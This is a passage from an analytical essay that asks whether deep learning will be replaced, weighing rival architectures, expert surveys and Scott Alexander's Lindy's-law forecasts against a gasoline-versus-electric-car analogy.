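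*From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the possibility, so far unproven, that learning from human concepts leaves AI systems unable to form new concepts from raw data. If so, larger models that learned in the same way would have the same limitation.

Governments have mostly regulated AI as Congress regulated exhaust in 1970, by setting requirements that companies can meet without changing their underlying technology. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets rules for testing, documentation and human oversight in high-risk uses, and a deep learning system can comply with all of them. A law that demanded proof of correctness would be more like California's zero-emission mandate, which gasoline cars could not meet.

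Of these conditions, AI best meets reuse, at least for rivals to deep learning that rely on matrix multiplication. Researchers normally report which chips they used, so anyone can check whether a particular rival relies on it.

### Five candidates

A *state-space model* reads a text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, so each new word takes the same amount of work. A transformer compares each new word with all the earlier ones, a step called attention, so the work per word grows as the text gets longer. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe et al., 2024) compares the two kinds of model, trained on the same data with about 8 billion weights each. The state-space models matched the transformer on many tasks but were worse at copying details from earlier text, such as a number from a phone book.

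A mixed model did best, beating the transformer on all 12 standard tests by an average of 2.65 points, although only 7% of its layers used attention. The transformer can apparently adopt a rival's best feature, as the gasoline car did, but the rival contributed far more to the mixed model than the electric car did to the gasoline car.

Diffusion language models, which don't write word by word, have also caught up with transformers of similar size that do. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie et al., 2025) reports that LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights, scored 65.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.4% for Meta's Llama 3 of the same size. But LLaDA is itself a transformer, and it changes how text is generated while leaving the architecture almost unchanged.

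*World models* learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings, including the effects of their own actions. Assran and colleagues (2025) trained one, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. Using V-JEPA 2 to plan, a robot arm picked up a cup and placed it correctly in 80% of trials, compared with 15% for Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded robot actions. Both models use transformers, so the result is evidence for a different training goal but not for or against a different architecture.

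*Neuro-symbolic* systems combine trained networks with explicit logic. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh et al., 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, which pairs a language model that adds points and lines to the diagram with a solver that makes the deductions. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, while GPT-4, a leading language model of the time, solved none. The solver alone, which uses no deep learning, solved 14, more than half of the full system's total.

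That advantage did not last long. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad while working in ordinary language, without a solver. The comparison is loose because the contest covers more than geometry, but it shows how quickly the dominant approach can catch up in the area where a rival is strongest.

Brain-like hardware is the furthest behind. Abreu and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model with 370 million weights to Loihi 2, an Intel research chip that works partly with brief pulses. In preliminary results, it ran up to three times as fast as transformers on a small graphics chip, using half the energy. The models that Waleffe and colleagues compared had over 20 times as many weights, and leading commercial models have even more. The model on Loihi 2 was also a product of deep learning, an ordinary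 trained network adapted to the chip.

So four of these five candidates would leave deep learning in place even if they succeeded completely. Only neuro-symbolic systems might replace it, depending on how much of the work the neural network still does. Most headlines about the end of the transformer would therefore describe a change within deep learning, much as a switch from gasoline to diesel keeps the internal combustion engine.

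### What the experts disagree about

Critics of today's language models usually say the models cannot lead to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. According to Fortune (2025), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in early 2025 that nobody would get to human-level AI just by scaling up language models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that AI needs something more. In an earlier reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, titled *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, he answered "Probably so."

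LeCun expects the first AGI to use deep learning but not language models, so deep learning would survive if he is right. Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else.

Many researchers share their doubts. The AAAI panel surveyed 475 people, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in companies. The Decoder reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and that over 60% thought human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic.

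The second figure is less general than it sounds. A little over 55% of respondents chose to answer the questions on reasoning, and 61.8% of those gave that answer, which is about 160 people, or a third of everyone surveyed. People who like symbolic methods were probably more likely to answer those questions. The survey also asked whether current approaches would be enough for AGI. An approach can fall short of that and still be the best one available for decades. Gasoline cars held the market for a century without ever becoming clean.

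The survey is also old by the standards of the field. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it estimated 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out a month before the AAAI report. By May 2026, its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was 16 hours or more, and it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure times above 16 hours.

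This is strong evidence against the view that language models were about to stall in early 2025. It is weaker evidence on whether they can do everything, because the tasks have clear goals and mostly involve programming. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the debate, notes that both sides expect scores to keep rising but disagree about whether the improvement carries over to truly new tasks. According to Fortune (2026), prominent AI figures at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 were still divided over how close current models were to human intelligence.

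### Scott Alexander's argument

Alexander thinks people can set this dispute aside when they estimate how soon AGI might arrive. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he grants that AGI may need a new paradigm and asks how long one would take. He relies on *Lindy's law*, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted already. For an approach of age T,

P(lasts t more years) = T / (T + t)

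The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived this by assuming that we are observing the approach at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An approach that is T years old lasts at least t more years only if this fraction is at most T / (T + t), and the chance of that is T / (T + t).

Alexander counts 9 years since the transformer and 16 since modern deep learning, so he gets even odds of an advance as revolutionary as the transformer within 9 years and one as revolutionary as deep learning within 16. The chance is 25% within a third of the elapsed time, which is 3 years for transformers and about 5 for deep learning. He points out that people who think language models will be enough to reach AGI expect it in roughly the same time, so needing a new paradigm is no reason to treat AGI as remote.

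The odds depend a great deal on when the clock starts. The table shows how the rule's forecasts for 2026 vary with this choice.

| What counts as the start | Age | Replaced within 5 years | Replaced within 10 years | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers, 2017 | 9 | 36% | 53% | 2035 |
| Deep learning takes over, 2015 | 11 | 31% | 48% | 2037 |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 24% | 38% | 2042 |
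| Backpropagation becomes popular, 1986 | 40 | 11% | 20% | 2066 |

The rule that things last about as long again can refer to their median or their average remaining life, and the choice also affects the estimate. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander uses the same formula, which treats a thing's present age as its median remaining life, to estimate a 22% chance that the seven-year trend of rapid AI progress ends within two years. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about signals from alien civilisations, uses the average instead. If the average equals the present age, its derivation gives a [T / (T + t)]² chance of lasting t more years. The trend then has a 40% chance of ending within two years, and transformers have a 44% chance of being replaced within three.

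The physicist Carlton Caves objects to the rule itself in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). He accepts that a thing we come across at random is equally likely to be in the first or second half of its life, but this helps only while we do not know its age. Once we know its age, we have to base a forecast on what we know about how long such things last.

To make the point, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. Under Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of living to twice its current age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six dogs over ten years old, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live that long. Gott declined. Caves would have won all six bets, because none of the dogs lived to twice its age at the time of the offer.

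Caves concludes that the rule is the best guess only when we can't identify any time scale for the thing we're predicting. AI has a few time scales, such as the five or six years over which companies write off servers and the roughly 25 years for which symbolic AI led the field. None of them limits how long deep learning can last in the way biology limits a dog's lifespan. Alexander's rule is therefore a fair starting point for someone who knows nothing else about the subject, which is how he intends it to be used.

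### Testing the rule on gasoline cars

Suppose that gasoline's dominance began in 1902 and ended when sales of conventional cars peaked in 2017. The rule would have given these forecasts.

| | Made in 1920 | Made in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Age of gasoline's dominance | 18 years | 108 years |
| Even odds of ending by | 1938 | 2118 |
| Middle 50% of forecast | 1926 to 1974 | 2046 to 2334 |
| Middle 95% of forecast | 1920 to 2622 | 2012 to 6222 |
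| Chance of lasting until 2017 | 16% | 94% |

The end date forecast in 1920 was much too early, and the one forecast in 2010 was much too late. The ranges that include 2017 are too wide to be useful to a carmaker.

These misses don't refute the rule. Events with a 16% or a 6% chance do happen, and the two forecasts concern the same technology. Any single case will also produce errors like these, because a forecast that doubles the present age is always too early in the first half of a thing's life and too late in the second. For gasoline cars, it would have been about right only around 1960. *The Lindy effect*, a forum post that quotes a paper on the subject, similarly argues that experiments can't really refute the rule as a statement of what we should believe, so it is better to ask which assumptions justify it.

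How well the 2010 forecast did also depends on what counts as the end of gasoline's dominance. If dominance ends only when gasoline loses half the market, it had not ended by 2025. The forecast gave that outcome an 88% chance, so it did well by that definition.

The rule estimates how long a technology will last from its age alone, so it leaves out evidence about how the technology is doing. In 2010, the rule would have predicted another century for gasoline cars, even though the price of laptop batteries suggested that gasoline cars might soon have a serious competitor. Caves argues that such evidence is usually more useful than a careful estimate from age. For deep learning, this means watching the five conditions and updating the odds that it will be replaced when one of the conditions changes.

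### Would a successor start where language models stop?

Alexander's second argument is that forecasters can keep extrapolating from today's language models even if something else replaces them. He expects the leading companies to avoid risky alternatives while scaling still works. If scaling stops working, he expects them to spend a few months trying proposals they already have, and one of these to continue the trend from where it stopped. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he says most of that time was spent scaling up, and the companies already have the computers.

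This is plausible for a new architecture that runs on the chips companies already own. The transformer is a good precedent because it beat the best earlier translation systems in the paper that introduced it.

The argument is much weaker for a method that needs a different complementary technology. Rechargeable lithium batteries took more than thirty years to get from Exxon's laboratory to production cars, and no carmaker could have shortened that to a few months by trying everything already available in 1976. If the best successor to deep learning needs brain-like chips at a scale nobody has built, AI companies would have to build them first, however much money they had.

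Alexander's own example of changing technologies shows another way the claim could fail. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he describes how several kinds of jet replaced propellers, each raising the airspeed record. The record then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres per hour because nobody had a strong enough reason to pay for a successor. AI companies have far stronger commercial reasons to fund a successor to deep learning, but they can succeed only if one exists.

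Alexander's argument also assumes that companies will not switch before the old method stalls. Gasoline cars lost buyers while their engines were still improving, because electric cars were improving faster. A rival could replace deep learning the same way, for example by doing the same work at a tenth of the cost. It would then arrive earlier than he expects, and the trend might bend upwards.

*From AGI to ASI* is more cautious than he is. It calls forecasts beyond a change of paradigm "quite vacuous", because nobody knows how much computing power, data or energy the new paradigm would need. That seems right for a change of principle, but extrapolation is probably still the best available guess for a change of architecture.

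Alexander thinks advances may come sooner than Lindy's law suggests, because the number of AI researchers is growing fast. His list of landmarks seems to support this, with gaps of 43, 7, 5 and 2 years between the multilayer perceptron of 1967 and the reasoning models of 2024. But the recent entries, such as training chatbots on human ratings, are smaller changes than the early ones. Anyone who lists landmarks will also remember more of the recent ones, so the gaps would shrink even if progress were steady.

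### AI systems that do research

Researchers can use language models to test alternatives to language models, whereas a gasoline engine could not help anyone design a battery. It is hard to say whether this would bring a replacement closer.

*The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) compares science to a walker who always takes the steepest way down and gets stuck in the nearest valley, unable to see a deeper one behind a ridge. Reviewers, grant agencies and years of training keep scientists working with established methods. An AI system has no career or doctorate tied to those methods. Its training data include ideas that people gave up on, and it could match these with unsolved problems.

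Mabrok also sees the opposite danger. If people use AI mainly to speed up work within the existing approach, that approach becomes more productive and harder to leave. He says most AI for science already works this way, though he gives no count. His paper argues from historical examples, which can show what might happen but not how likely it is.

AI could speed up or delay the replacement of transformers, depending on which research it is used for. Suppose that a rival method needs 100 years of one researcher's work to match today's transformers, and that five people are working on it, so they will need 20 years. If AI makes everyone ten times as productive, they will catch up in two years, provided that transformers don't improve in the meantime. If companies use AI only to improve transformers, the five will still need 20 years to match today's transformers, and by then transformers will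 be better.

Companies will probably apply AI research assistants first to the method that earns them money. But the assistants also make other methods easier to try, because they can write the specialised software that an unusual method lacks. That would weaken one part of the hardware lottery. The assistants help less with experiments, because a large test still takes as much computing power as before.

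Automated research should also help more with improving architectures than with finding new principles. An AI system can try thousands of variations on an architecture and keep those that score best on a standard test. A new principle may score badly for years, as neural networks did, and a system that selects by score would drop it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a stronger view, held by some sceptics, that people will have to make the conceptual leaps because current systems cannot make them reliably. Automated research seems likely to shorten the life of individual architectures, but it could either shorten or prolong the life of deep learning as a whole.

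### The objection from a single case

Historians have written so much about the electric car partly because it came back. Most defeated technologies did not, so anyone who generalizes from the electric car will overestimate how often they return. The case also provides only one waiting time, about a century, which is very weak evidence for forecasting how long another technology would take to return.

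The best reply is that the car's history can still suggest causes to look for in other cases. The table applies the five conditions to the return of neural networks around 2012 and to the steam car, which never came back, although General Motors tried it again in 1969.

| Condition | Neural networks | Steam cars since the 1960s |
|---|---|---|
| Complement matured elsewhere | Yes, graphics chips for video games | No |
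| Niche paid for the rival | A little, for reading handwriting on cheques | No |
| Leader had a fault it could not remove | Yes, nobody could write adequate rules for recognising photographs | None that steam would have cured, since steam cars also burn fuel |
| Someone with power cared | Hardly | Briefly, because of smog |
| Rival could reuse existing stock | Yes | Yes, including filling stations |

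Steam cars could use nearly everything built for gasoline cars, and for a while they had official interest, but this was not enough. Neural networks returned with almost no help from governments. A rival that does something the leader cannot do at all may need no support except from customers, so the fourth condition is probably the least important of the five in AI.

Hooker describes an older case, in which Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical computer in 1837 but never built it, in part because he could not get parts made precisely enough. Engineers rediscovered his main ideas about a century later, when they could build computers from vacuum tubes developed for radio and radar. The missing complement again came from another industry. Hooker adds that a breakthrough usually needs several things to go right at once, and that the lack of any one can prevent it.

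These cases are a weak test, because we already know how each ended and could have chosen conditions to fit. They do make it less likely that dependence on a missing part, such as the battery, was peculiar to cars. They give little help in predicting when a replacement will arrive. The missing part took about a century to arrive for both Babbage's ideas and the electric car, and about four decades after Minsky and Papert's 1969 criticism for neural networks. In each case the wait depended on when another industry happened to produce that part, which nobody could have predicted from the age of the leading technology.
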